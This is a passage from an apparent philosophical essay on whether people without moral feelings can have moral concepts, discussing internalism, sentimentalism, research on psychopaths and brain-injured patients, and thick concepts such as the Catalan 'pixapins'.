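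The diagnosis is less informative about a severely depressed woman who has promised to ring her mother. Last month she would have wanted to keep the promise. Today she judges just as firmly that she ought to, but has no inclination to do it. She still seems to know everything about promises that she knew last month. Sawyer can say that the woman's grasp was never complete, so the principle doesn't apply to her, but then something other than moral ignorance must explain why she lost the inclination. In *Thinking about Morality*, Sawyer makes the more cautious claim that a lack of motivation *can* be a form of moral ignorance, which seems right.

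### Alice and the affectless judge

Alice used to resent unfairness, and she may still feel guilty when she lies and angry when other people break their promises. The affectless judge has never felt any of these things. An internalist who accepts that Alice judges things unfair can therefore adopt a weaker requirement, perhaps that a person must have had the response at some time or must still have it in connection with other moral concepts.

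It isn't obvious why guilt about lying should help Alice have the concept of fairness. Perhaps it shows her what it is like for something to matter morally, so she knows what she is denying when she says that fairness doesn't matter. The affectless judge may not know in the same way what she is asserting when she says that lying is wrong. But this seems to be a difference in how well the two understand morality, and Sawyer allows that people can think with concepts they understand badly.

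The two women also differ in that a good argument might bring back Alice's resentment, which a false theory took away, but no argument could make the affectless judge feel indignant. If the judge lacks moral knowledge, as Sawyer's view implies, arguments and testimony may be unable to supply at least some of it. In *Thinking about Morality*, Sawyer says that a person's more abstract moral understanding depends partly on her ability to empathise, but also on how much time she spends finding out the facts and reflecting on them, and on when and where she lives. Someone who couldn't empathise would be at a disadvantage, but she could partly make up for it in other ways.

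Sawyer does think that having a concept that doesn't reduce to other concepts requires causal contact with the things it applies to. Burge had suggested that a chemist in a world without water could acquire the concept of water by theorising about hydrogen and oxygen, but Sawyer thinks the chemist would acquire only the concept of H₂O. She also thinks moral concepts are irreducible, so the requirement applies to them.

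The affectless judge can meet this condition. Sawyer says children first acquire moral concepts from examples, when someone tells them they have been kind or selfish, fair or mean. A child without moral feelings would hear such remarks too, and their behaviour would often prompt them.

### What a sentimentalist could accept

A sentimentalist could adopt the structure of Sawyer's view by saying that full grasp of "wrong" requires a readiness to feel guilt and anger, and that people without this readiness grasp the concept only partly. Sawyer, however, thinks such people lack knowledge of objective moral properties, which can motivate without any desire. The sentimentalist thinks that someone might learn many moral truths and still lack the readiness to feel guilt and anger. Prinz can't accept even the structure, because on his view a person without the emotion hasn't made a moral judgment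 at all.

Kauppinen accepts sentimentalism about moral intuitions but not about moral judgments. An intuition, in his sense, is an experience in which something seems right or wrong, whether or not the person believes that it is, just as one of two lines can look longer to someone who knows they are equal. He argues that moral intuitions consist of emotions and motivate by themselves. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Kauppinen suggests he can't because turning Jim in doesn't seem right to him. Moral judgments, by contrast, are ordinary beliefs. People can reach them without feeling anything, by reasoning from other moral beliefs or by accepting what someone tells them.

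Kauppinen illustrates the difference with survivors' accounts of the bombing of Hiroshima. He already believed that it is wrong to bomb civilians indiscriminately, even to end a just war sooner. When he read the accounts, the bombing seemed wrong to him in a way that made him more confident in his belief. An affectless judge could read the same accounts and share the belief. On Kauppinen's view, she would have the concept of wrongness but lack a source of evidence, which could be a serious loss in difficult cases.

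Kauppinen does connect judgment with motivation in people who are fully competent with moral concepts. When they think they ought to do something, they implicitly think that certain attitudes are fitting, and this gives them some motivation if they are practically rational. People who are only minimally competent may have no such implicit thought. Kauppinen compares them to someone who can think that a thing is spherical though she would draw only a few of the consequences. Her tendency to defer to other people can help determine what she is thinking about. He says minimally competent people possess moral concepts "parasitically on others", and he calls their moral beliefs opaque because it isn't clear to them what they are committing themselves to. They can be unmoved by these beliefs without being irrational.

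Kauppinen thinks that people who can't have moral intuitions may still form genuine moral beliefs, though they may have to rely on others for justification or even for reference. This is close to what a defender of deference wants to say about the affectless judge. But Kauppinen says only that a minimally competent person's dispositions must be "close enough" to those of fully competent thinkers. The affectless judge could easily meet this standard if the relevant dispositions are those for drawing inferences and classifying cases, but a sentimentalist may insist that they include dispositions to feel.

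Kauppinen also suggests that social intuitions might replace the missing moral ones. It might seem to a woman with no moral sentiments that murder is worse than lying, but he would call this a sense that moral people would disapprove more of murder. That sounds like inverted-commas use again. However, other people's disapproval could be her evidence even if her belief is about murder itself. Similarly, a deaf man who tunes a piano by watching a meter uses the needle as evidence that a string is flat.

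A person with opaque moral beliefs can still act on them if she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith argues that externalists have to attribute this desire to good people in general, which turns morality into a fetish. A good person wants to help her friend, and the rightness of helping is not her only reason. Kauppinen answers that externalists needn't think good people are like this, since intuitions and practical rationality can motivate them too. The affectless judge might have to depend on the desire to do what is right, so Smith's complaint might apply to her. But the complaint would be about her character, and it assumes that she can think about what is right.

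### Disagreeing with eccentric people

Alice is a problem for conceptual-role accounts because she no longer goes from judging something unfair to caring about it. David Merli argues in *Possessing Moral Concepts* (2009) that the problem is much more general. People disagree about which acts are wrong, about moral theory, and about whether moral failings give anyone a reason or a motive to do better. Some of their views are eccentric, but they are still disagreeing with one another about morality. Merli concludes that they share moral concepts, which counts against theories that explain a concept by its role in a person's thinking. He thinks tracking theories like Fodor's also fail to explain moral disagreement.

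Suppose Alice sits on a hospital committee with a utilitarian who thinks guilt is useless and a Calvinist who thinks everyone deserves to feel guilty. They disagree about whether a waiting list is unfair and whether its unfairness would matter. A theory that makes guilt or indignation a condition of having the concept implies that some of them don't really disagree with the others, because they don't share the concept. Warren (2018) takes up Merli's demand for "semantic common ground", an account of what such people have in common when they use moral words.

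The problem is hard to avoid by leaving the required response vague. In an earlier paper, *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, Merli argued that philosophers who treat moral disagreements as clashes of attitude must specify the attitudes. Otherwise, according to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, they cannot distinguish moral judgments from other sorts of assessment. But the more precisely they specify the attitudes, the more likely it is that some eccentric person will lack them.

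Merli's argument is strong against conditions on *having* a moral concept but weaker against conditions on mastering one. Peacocke could say that Alice's concept of fairness is deferential, and Sawyer says that Alice only partially grasps it. Sawyer's answer fits better, because Alice knows what other people think about fairness and has decided they are mistaken. An affectless judge with no theory of her own could defer to others much more easily.

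### A community in which most people are moved

Some internalists allow for individual amoralists by applying their motivation requirement to communities. James Dreier proposed in 1990 that moral judgments motivate people in normal conditions, which leaves room for exceptions. Jon Tresan and Matthew Bedke later defended versions of internalism on which an individual can be unmoved by her moral judgments as long as they are connected in the right way to other people's motivation, or to the purpose that moral judgments serve.

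On Tresan's version, a belief might count as a moral judgment only if motivation accompanies it, even though the motivation comes from something other than the belief. Similarly, a woman is a widow only if she has had a spouse, but the spouse isn't part of her. Kauppinen objects to applying the motivation requirement to individuals, because people can form moral beliefs through reasoning or testimony without any accompanying feeling. But he leaves open the communal version, on which people can have genuine moral beliefs only if someone in their community has moral intuitions and the motivation that comes with them.

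Comparing two imaginary communities makes the communal version plausible. In the first, everyone except one woman has some motivation to avoid what they call wrong. In the second, nobody has ever had any such motivation. They sort acts into "wrong" and "not wrong" as grammarians sort nouns by gender, and they never object to an act or regret one. It seems that the second community's word doesn't mean what ours does, while the woman in the first simply doesn't care about wrongness. An internalist can therefore accept her case and still hold that moral concepts are essentially connected with motivation.

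The requirement can't be that most people *now* have the motivation. Suppose the woman's neighbours die one by one until she is the last person in her community. Before the last neighbour died, she thought that lying is wrong, and it would be strange if she couldn't think so afterwards. So other people's past motivation must be able to count towards her having the concept of wrongness, much as Newton's successors can go on using his words after his death.

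Bedke's theory can explain this by proposing that moral judgments have the purpose of motivating people, and that a judgment can have this purpose even when it fails to motivate, as a heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood. The proposal applies easily to Alice, whose judgments about fairness used to move her. How well it applies to someone who has never been moved depends more on where the purpose comes from. Her judgments might not have the purpose if it comes from the normal working of each person's own mind, but they could have it from the start if it comes from the practice in which she learned the word, as a fire alarm that has never worked is still for warning people of fires.

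For a sentimentalist, the communal requirement would have to be that some people feel guilt or anger, since motivation alone is not enough. The affectless judge would then need both other people's feelings and a suitable connection with those people. Merely living among them isn't enough, because a parrot that lives among conscientious people and says "wrong" has made no moral judgment. Unlike the parrot, the judge can give reasons, accept correction and see when someone is contradicting her.

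## Psychopaths and patients who lost moral feeling through brain injury

Two groups of real people come close to being affectless judges. Psychopaths seem never to have felt much guilt or sympathy, although they learned to talk among people who did. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain had the ordinary feelings when they learned moral words, but lost many of those feelings as adults. The difference resembles the one between Marmor's students who had been blind since infancy and those who lost their sight in their teens. If people need moral feelings to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, the patients should still have the concepts and the psychopaths should lack them.

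Researchers usually identify psychopaths with Robert Hare's checklist, which covers traits such as callousness, habitual lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Scores run from 0 to 40, and the usual threshold is 30. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea that such people are blind to morality back to the eighteenth century. The best-known version comes from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 compared a patient to a colour-blind man. The patient could repeat moral words and say that he understood them, but Cleckley thought the patient had no way of discovering that he didn't understand them.

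If Cleckley was right, his patient was worse off than blind people, who at least know that others can see. But this was only a psychiatrist's impression, and testing it requires a way to distinguish people who understand what "wrong" means from people who have only noticed what others forbid.

### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

The test that philosophers cite most often comes from Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who wanted to show that small children don't treat all rules alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he took his criteria from philosophers' attempts to define morality. A child hears about somebody breaking a rule and says whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at a school in another country, and asks the child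 to explain why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

James Blair gave a version of this moral/conventional task to offenders in 1995. Dolan and Fullam (2010) later used the same eight stories in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, takes another's bag or smashes the school piano. In the conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the participant said whether the act was all right, how bad it was from 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right if the teacher said anybody could do it.

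Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of story alike and mentioned the victim's welfare less often. Doris and Stich (2012) add in *As a Matter of Fact* that autistic children and children with Down syndrome have little trouble with the task, so the psychopaths' answers seemed to reflect more than a general difficulty in thinking about rules.

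But the psychopaths erred in a direction that Blair hadn't expected. Someone who thinks hitting is wrong only because it breaks a rule should say that it's fine once the teacher allows it. Blair's psychopaths tended to say instead that even things like talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed them. Neil Levy nevertheless took the result to show that psychopaths see hurting someone as no more wrong than double-parking, since both merely break a rule. His reading assumes that the men weren't saying what they thought. That may well be true, since men in a psychiatric institution have good reason to sound strict about morality, as Sackris points out. But if this is why they answered as they did, their answers are poor evidence that they couldn't tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

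The sample was also tiny, and Sackris notes that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction as the comparison group did. Blair had identified the men as psychopaths from their files, using a shortened checklist. Their average adjusted score was 31.6, so some may have been below the usual threshold. Doris and Stich's summary, that imprisoned psychopaths are unable to draw the distinction, is too strong even for the men Blair tested, since four of them drew it.

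Dolan and Fullam gave the stories to 115 boys in secure care and young offenders' institutions in north-west England. Of these, 45 had high psychopathy scores, 31 had medium scores and 39 had low scores. Under the ordinary school rules, all three groups distinguished the moral stories from the conventional ones equally well. When the teacher allowed everything, the high scorers distinguished them less well than the medium scorers. This supports Blair only weakly, since one would expect the high scorers to differ most from the low scorers.

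The boys with high scores also tended to be more lenient about both kinds of act than those with low scores, whereas Blair's psychopaths had been too strict. Staff at the institutions never saw the boys' answers, so the boys may have had less reason to make a good impression. Sackris says that every attempt to repeat Blair's result has failed, including this study. Dolan and Fullam call it a partial replication, which seems fairer.

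### Removing the incentive to call everything wrong

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, redesigned the task so that nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. They tested 109 prisoners with widely varying psychopathy scores and compared them with healthy people outside prison. Participants knew in advance that exactly half of the acts were moral wrongs, so a prisoner who put talking in class in that category would have one place fewer for acts like hitting. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but intelligence and some of the narrower groups of traits that make up the score did.

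Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new design also made the task easier. A prisoner who feels sure about most of the acts can classify the rest by counting. Levy adds that intelligence helps people pick up patterns in how others use words, and someone who had learned "wrong" only by listening might rely on those patterns. He reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers. If so, the correlation was about 0.73, which is surprisingly high for a distinction that four-year-olds are supposed to draw, and the forced choice may have turned the task partly into a puzzle.

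Levy also points out that prisoners with high scores on the checklist's affective items, such as shallow emotion and lack of remorse, did do worse. This result matters more for the affectless judge than the one about the total score. Only four of the checklist's twenty items are affective, and each item is worth up to two points, so a man could score zero on all four and still reach 32, above the usual threshold. Few people would have such a profile, but comparing people with high and low total scores is at best a rough way to compare people without moral feelings to people with them.

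### Doubts about the task

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Turiel's questions identify moral judgments only if moral wrongs are the ones that no authority can permit, and philosophers have never agreed on a definition of morality that guarantees this. Most of the studies also use schoolyard offences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists others that some cultures take very seriously, such as apostasy, speaking ill of the dead and marrying a cousin, and notes that researchers have never used most of them in the task.

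The children in these studies may have been responding largely to how serious an act seemed. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker chose conventional offences that seemed as serious as the moral ones, ordinary children stopped distinguishing between them. David Shoemaker cites their result as a reason to draw no conclusions from Blair's study about whether psychopaths are responsible for their actions. In an experiment by Edward Royzman and colleagues, adults who did badly on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. It would be absurd to infer from this that unreflective people have no concept of wrongness, and Blair's psychopaths made the same kind of mistake.

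Passing the task may not prove much either. Levy argues that every concept that applies to things because of further facts about them has a kind of independence from authority. A teacher can no more make a smashed piano undamaged than she can make it right to smash it. So a person might sort the stories correctly by noticing which acts cause damage or pain, without thinking of any of them as morally wrong.

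### Dilemmas and questionnaires

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies that used tests other than the moral/conventional task, with 4,376 participants in total. In some studies, participants judged whether it is right to harm one person to save several, for instance by diverting a runaway train. Others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In these, participants say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and researchers classify their reasons by whether they concern self-interest, authority or general principles.

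The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in the answers. This may be an overestimate, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. In the dilemmas, "atypical" means more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. A conscientious utilitarian would also give such answers, so they don't necessarily show that someone's moral judgment is impaired.

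In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, those with higher psychopathy scores said that harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) mattered less to their moral judgments. These differences are larger, but they aren't obviously failures of understanding, since Alice, the libertarian philosopher, could recognise fairness while giving it no weight.

Other reviews also count against a large deficit. In 2013, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed the moral/conventional task and five other kinds of test, and concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments seem subtle. Sackris reports that Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research in 2020 and found psychopaths as capable of moral judgment as comparison groups. More recently, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between criminal offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral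 decisions, although separate groups of psychopathic traits were related to those decisions in different ways.

Findings about the affective traits conflict. These traits were associated with worse performance in the forced-choice study, but Marshall and colleagues mention an unpublished study of 29 offenders in which men with greater affective deficits appealed to advanced moral reasons more often. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially affective ones, were more likely to say they would do it but no more likely to say it was acceptable.

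All these tests might still miss a deficit. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles rather than judgments about causing distress. Someone might know from conversation that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong, yet see little wrong with frightening a colleague for fun.

### What psychopaths may have in place of a full grasp

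Prinz thinks that psychopaths only seem to understand morality. As Sackris quotes him, they "do not possess moral concepts", or at least their concepts are fundamentally different from other people's. This fits his view that the emotion is the moral judgment. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine also hold that psychopaths don't mean what others mean by moral words. On such views, a psychopath who calls theft wrong is relying on other people's use of the word, perhaps using it in inverted commas.

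Shaun Nichols makes a weaker claim, that psychopaths' moral concepts are impaired. He thinks people in Turiel's task treat a violation as moral when it breaks a rule they have learned and also arouses strong feeling, and psychopaths could learn the rules without the feeling. Blair and his colleagues found in 1997 that psychopaths' feelings are abnormal in a rather specific way. They showed pictures to 18 psychopaths and measured how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. The psychopaths reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to a shark's mouth or a coiled snake.

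Sackris doubts that anyone could have a specifically moral impairment, because brain research has found no separate faculty of moral judgment. But an impairment can mainly affect one activity even if that activity has no faculty of its own. There is no faculty of cooking, for example, yet losing the sense of smell harms a cook much more than a carpenter. A weak response to other people's distress could likewise do most of its damage in morality. Sackris's claim that researchers have found little sign of such damage is stronger.

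Other researchers think psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser concluded this in 2010, after finding that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. Doris and Stich describe a survey in which Nichols asked students about John, who has killed people for their money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. An overwhelming majority said that John really understands that it's wrong. A slight majority said that Bill, a mathematician, doesn't really understand this. Bill also feels nothing when people are hurt, but he never hurts anyone, because he thinks doing so is irrational.

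This result is hard to reconcile with Prinz's own survey, in which nearly everyone thought that Frank, who felt nothing about marijuana, didn't really think smoking it was wrong. Perhaps the students credited John with understanding because they wanted to hold him responsible for the killings. They may have been less willing to credit Bill with understanding because his reason for not hurting people sounds so unlike a moral one.

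Victor Kumar took a position between these in 2016. He argues that Blair's studies show that psychopaths don't fully grasp moral concepts, but not that they have no grasp of them at all. In his terms, they make "proto moral judgments". This is close to what a defender of deference says about Bert and arthritis. But a partial grasp doesn't explain why a psychopath's thoughts are about wrongness rather than some cruder idea, such as being against the rules. The way his community uses the word "wrong" could explain it.

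These views lead to different predictions. If psychopaths only repeat what they have heard, they should do well with familiar offences and badly with unfamiliar ones, and they should have no moral opinions beyond what they think society's opinions are. If they understand morality but don't care about it, they should judge unfamiliar offences as well as anyone, and only their choices should be unusual. On Kumar's view, they should get clear cases right but become unreliable when the answer depends on why an act is wrong.

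*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that bears on where psychopaths' opinions come from. American online workers judged dilemmas. Some said what they personally found acceptable, and others said what society would find acceptable. If people with high psychopathy scores merely misunderstood society's standards, their scores should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggest that they differ from others both in how they understand society's standards and in what they accept themselves. That counts somewhat against the idea that they only repeat their community's opinions, although a person who says he finds something acceptable may mean only that it doesn't bother him.

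Unfamiliar offences would make a better test of whether someone depends on other people's verdicts. Blind participants made sensible judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, which showed that they hadn't just memorised facts about colour. Researchers could ask psychopaths about invented offences in the same way. Suppose each islander keeps a row of stones, one for every relative who has died, and a visitor rearranges a row because it looks untidy. Someone with an independent grasp of wrongness should be able to say how bad this is and whether the chief's permission would make it acceptable, while someone who depends on other people's verdicts would first have to hear what the islanders think.

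However, a person who defers only about meaning, as Bert did, would reach a verdict by himself without having to wait. He might get it wrong, and his response to correction would then be revealing. If an islander explained to him why rearranging the stones is worse than bad manners, he should conclude that he had been mistaken about whether it was wrong, and he should judge the next offence better. A person who used "wrong" in inverted commas would conclude only that he had been mistaken about the islanders. These two reactions would be hard to tell apart in people who lie habitually.

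### Patients who judge as they did before

Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the lower part of the forehead. Doris and Stich report that these patients have normal intelligence, do as well as other people on Kohlberg's tests, and make the same judgments about hypothetical cases. But after their injuries, many who had led exemplary lives made disastrous business and personal decisions, ignored social conventions, and treated other people badly. Damasio's group called the condition "acquired sociopathy".

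Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with these brain injuries are counterexamples to internalism, because they still make moral judgments but are no longer motivated by them. Part of her evidence was that the patients typically lack a response found in healthy people, whose skin conducts electricity better when they see something emotionally charged. The patients do show this response when something startles them, so their bodies are still capable of it. They also tend to show it when they act on their judgments, but not when they fail to act on them. Roskies therefore took its absence in moral situations as a sign that the patients weren't motivated.

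Internalists require only some motivation, and a weak motive might not produce a detectable skin response. The patients also make bad business decisions, so they may have trouble acting on many kinds of judgments. Roskies believes, though, that moral and social judgments are especially affected.

Michael Cholbi questioned whether the patients believe what they say. People usually judge what someone believes from her actions as well as her words, and when the two conflict, it isn't clear why the words should count for more. Kennett and Fine objected that the tests measure the wrong kind of judgment. A patient in a clinic who says that a man in a story ought to steal a drug is judging what a stranger should do. Internalism is mainly about what a person thinks she herself ought to do, here and now, and the patients may never make that judgment when it matters.

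Both replies may help the internalist, but neither gives much reason to think the patients have lost the concept of wrongness. A judgment about a stranger contains the concept just as much as a judgment about oneself. Even if Cholbi is right that the patients lack moral beliefs, they seem able to wonder whether stealing the drug is wrong, and wondering that requires the concept.

An internalist could say the injury has changed what the patients mean. Doris and Stich find this implausible, because tests show that the patients' language and general knowledge are intact. Social externalism adds another reason to doubt it. Suppose a bookkeeper has thought embezzlement wrong for forty years, and then surgeons remove a tumour from the front of her brain. Her neighbours go on using "wrong" as before. When they say embezzlement is wrong, she still sees that they agree with what she has always said,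 and she remembers her reasons for saying it. If ties like these gave Bert the concept of arthritis, they should let the bookkeeper keep the concept of wrongness.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues did find a difference in how such patients judge. Six patients were more willing than other people to approve of harming someone directly to save more lives, as when a group in hiding can escape discovery only by smothering a crying baby. Their answers to less upsetting dilemmas were normal. Disagreeing with most people about smothering the baby is little evidence that they lack the concept of wrongness, but it suggests that feeling still influences the moral judgments of people who learned to make them long ago.

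### Acquiring moral concepts and keeping them

In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. They behaved badly and showed little remorse, as patients injured later do, but unlike those patients they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. On the tests they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as small children often do.

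This looks like evidence that people need feeling to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. But there were only two patients, and such early damage probably affects much more than feeling. A child who has trouble learning from punishment will miss much of her moral education whatever she feels. It is also unclear whether these patients lacked the concept of wrongness. When a five-year-old says that stealing is wrong because you get sent to prison, her parents assume she knows it is wrong but has a poor idea of why, and they try to give her a better one.

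Psychopaths don't fit the pattern well either. Their feelings also seem to have been abnormal since childhood, but Marshall and colleagues found only a small, statistically non-significant correlation (0.10) between psychopathy and less developed reasoning on Kohlberg-style tests. If people needed normal moral feelings to acquire moral concepts, one would expect a much larger difference. Perhaps the feelings psychopaths do have, such as anger, are enough. Or perhaps people can acquire much of a moral concept by listening to others, as blind people do with colour. Psychopaths learned the word "wrong" from people who feel guilt, so their case is no evidence that a community could have the concept if nobody in it had ever felt guilt.

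Nichols also uses evidence about ordinary children to argue against Gibbard's view that judging an act wrong involves thinking that guilt would be fitting. Children pass Turiel's task by age four, but developmental psychologists say they don't understand guilt until about seven. If passing the task shows that a child can make moral judgments, then children make them before they can think about when guilt is fitting.

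Given the doubts about the task, that assumption is questionable. A defender of Gibbard could also say that four-year-olds have the concept by deference to adults, who do understand guilt. The argument doesn't show that children could acquire moral concepts without any feelings. A four-year-old can be furious at a boy who hits her, or upset by another child's crying, long before she understands guilt, and Nichols himself thinks feelings are part of moral judgment.

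The evidence is better that people can keep moral concepts after losing much of the feeling. Besides Damasio's patients, Sackris mentions someone whose conception of morality stayed the same after losing the entire limbic system, a group of brain structures closely involved in emotion. But all these patients may be drawing on past feelings. A possession condition of Peacocke's kind concerns what a thinker finds compelling now, so a sentimentalist who adopted one could say that the bookkeeper no longer fully grasps "wrong". She might then rely on her own earlier guilt and anger, much as a man who went blind at forty relies on having seen red, while a psychopath who never had such feelings would have to rely on other people's.

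## Outsiders who apply a community's moral words without sharing its values

In the Catalan countryside, people call some weekend visitors from Barcelona *pixapins*, literally "people who urinate on pine trees". The word is for those who don't show proper respect for the land, and country people usually feel contempt and resentment when they use it. FitzGerald and Goldie say in *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* that an anthropologist can learn to apply the word correctly without feeling either.

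Unlike a psychopath, the anthropologist presumably has the ordinary range of moral feelings, but she doesn't have them about these visitors because she doesn't share the locals' outlook. If she can still use their word as well as they do, then people can follow an evaluative practice without taking part in it, and perhaps an affectless judge could do the same with "wrong".

*Pixapins* expresses a thick concept. Bernard Williams named such concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and said that they are both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". The facts limit who can be called a *pixapins*, so it would be a mistake to apply the word to a man who had spent his weekends mending the village's walls. If the word does apply to someone, people have a reason to treat him differently, for instance by not letting him camp in their field.

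### Why an outsider might not know how to go on

R. M. Hare explained how a thick concept can both describe and evaluate by dividing it into two separate parts. One is a neutral description that determines what the word applies to, and the other is a positive or negative evaluation of whatever fits that description. If he was right, an outsider could learn the description, ignore the evaluation, and apply the word as reliably as any member of the community.

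In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued that outsiders may be unable to apply a community's moral words without sharing its values. He accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. But it doesn't follow that all cruel acts share a feature that can be described without the idea of cruelty. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing pain during a spinal tap is not. If cruel acts share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms, cruelty is "shapeless" at the neutral level, and a person who knew only neutral descriptions of past cases couldn't tell whether the next act was cruel.

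The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If a thick concept divides into a neutral description and a separate evaluation, someone could learn exactly what it applies to without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. So the concept doesn't divide in that way.

Learning what a concept applies to includes getting new cases right and recognising one's own mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is a person who can't even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". Many philosophers find it implausible that she could learn to pick out everything that people with that morality call lewd.

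The second premise is the controversial one, and McDowell didn't try to prove it. As Väyrynen points out, McDowell argued only that it could be true even though moral differences always depend on other differences. There might still be a neutral pattern that nobody has noticed, just as water was H₂O long before anyone knew it.

McDowell's requirement is also weaker than it may sound. In a passage quoted in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts* (Koons 2001), he allows that an outsider who doesn't share a community's admiration for a virtue could still predict how its members will use the word for it. He doubts only that she could do so without even trying to make sense of their admiration.

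### Entering an outlook in imagination

Williams describes an insightful observer who can anticipate how the locals will use their word, and even join in their discussions of it, without holding their values. But he has to grasp the point of the concept in imagination, rather than treat the word as merely a strange way of sorting neutral features of the world. Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, suggests why. A community singles out certain features of conduct because encouraging or discouraging them serves its existing interests, so nobody properly understands the concept without knowing why the community chose those features.

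Williams's observer will say that a boy is "what they call F", where F is one of the locals' concepts, but he won't call the boy F himself. Williams thinks the observer can add that the headman spoke truly when he called the boy F. Williams compares this to a school where only pupils may use the slang name "Weeds" for a certain building. A visitor can say that a pupil who said Robertson was at Weeds was right, but she may not say it herself.

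Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, finds the comparison imperfect, because the visitor could state the same fact using the building's ordinary name, whereas a thick concept may have no neutral equivalent. He prefers an analogy with time. People in 1960 knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but the same judgment would be false if we made it now.

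Moore's later paper on Kant, *Maxims and thick ethical concepts* (2006), distinguishes two ways of grasping a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand people who apply it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to apply it in her own thinking and in how she lives. For example, many readers of Victorian novels know which characters their neighbours would think unchaste, but would never think about their own friends in those terms.

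"Disengaged" doesn't quite describe an affectless judge's grasp of wrongness. The anthropologist doesn't adopt the locals' word as her own because she rejects or doesn't share their values. The affectless judge may reject nothing. She speaks for herself when she says that lying is wrong, and she may refuse to lie for that reason. Moore's description of engaged grasp doesn't mention guilt or anger, so she could meet much of it. But she may lack the understanding of the concept's point that even a disengaged anthropologist has.

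### A case that nobody has judged

Suppose some hill farmers use the word *velm* for a kind of impiety. A visitor's notebook records these settled cases:

- Selling water from a spring is velm, but selling cheese is not.
- Counting newborn lambs aloud is velm, but counting fence posts is not.
- Naming a baby in its first month is velm, but naming a boat before its launch is not.

Then an insurance company opens an office in the valley. One farmer insures next summer's barley against hail, and another insures his tractor. Nobody there has insured anything before, so there is no earlier verdict on either case to repeat.

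A pure deferrer has memorised the notebook and means by "velm" whatever the farmers mean. He gets the settled cases right. But the two farmers signed similar forms in the same office, and neither form looks much like anything on his list, so he has to guess or ask. He can still wonder whether insuring the barley is velm, and if he guesses that it isn't, he can be wrong. He has the concept of velm by the same standard on which Bert had the concept of arthritis.

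An imaginative outsider has asked herself what bothers the farmers about the things on the list. They believe that water, lambs and children are gifts from a god who may withhold them, whereas cheese, fence posts and boats are people's own work. They think it is insolent to treat a gift as something one is owed. The outsider doesn't believe in the god, but she predicts that insuring the barley will seem velm to the farmers, because the woman has put a price on a harvest she hasn't been given. She expects them not to object to insuring the tractor.

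An insider might reach the same verdicts without having to work them out, and she would also mind the barley being insured. She can also help settle whether insuring barley is velm. An old man might say it isn't, since it humbly admits that the god may send hail. The outsider could have foreseen his argument, and might even have suggested it to him. But if the farmers disagree about it, the outsider has no agreed usage to predict, and the farmers must decide how to use the word in their lives.

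Even when the farmers agree, predicting what they will say is different from applying their word correctly. Suppose they have misheard and think the woman insured her barn. The outsider should predict that they will call what she did harmless, though it was velm by their own standards. Väyrynen notes that discussions of shapelessness often blur this difference by treating whatever competent speakers say as correct.

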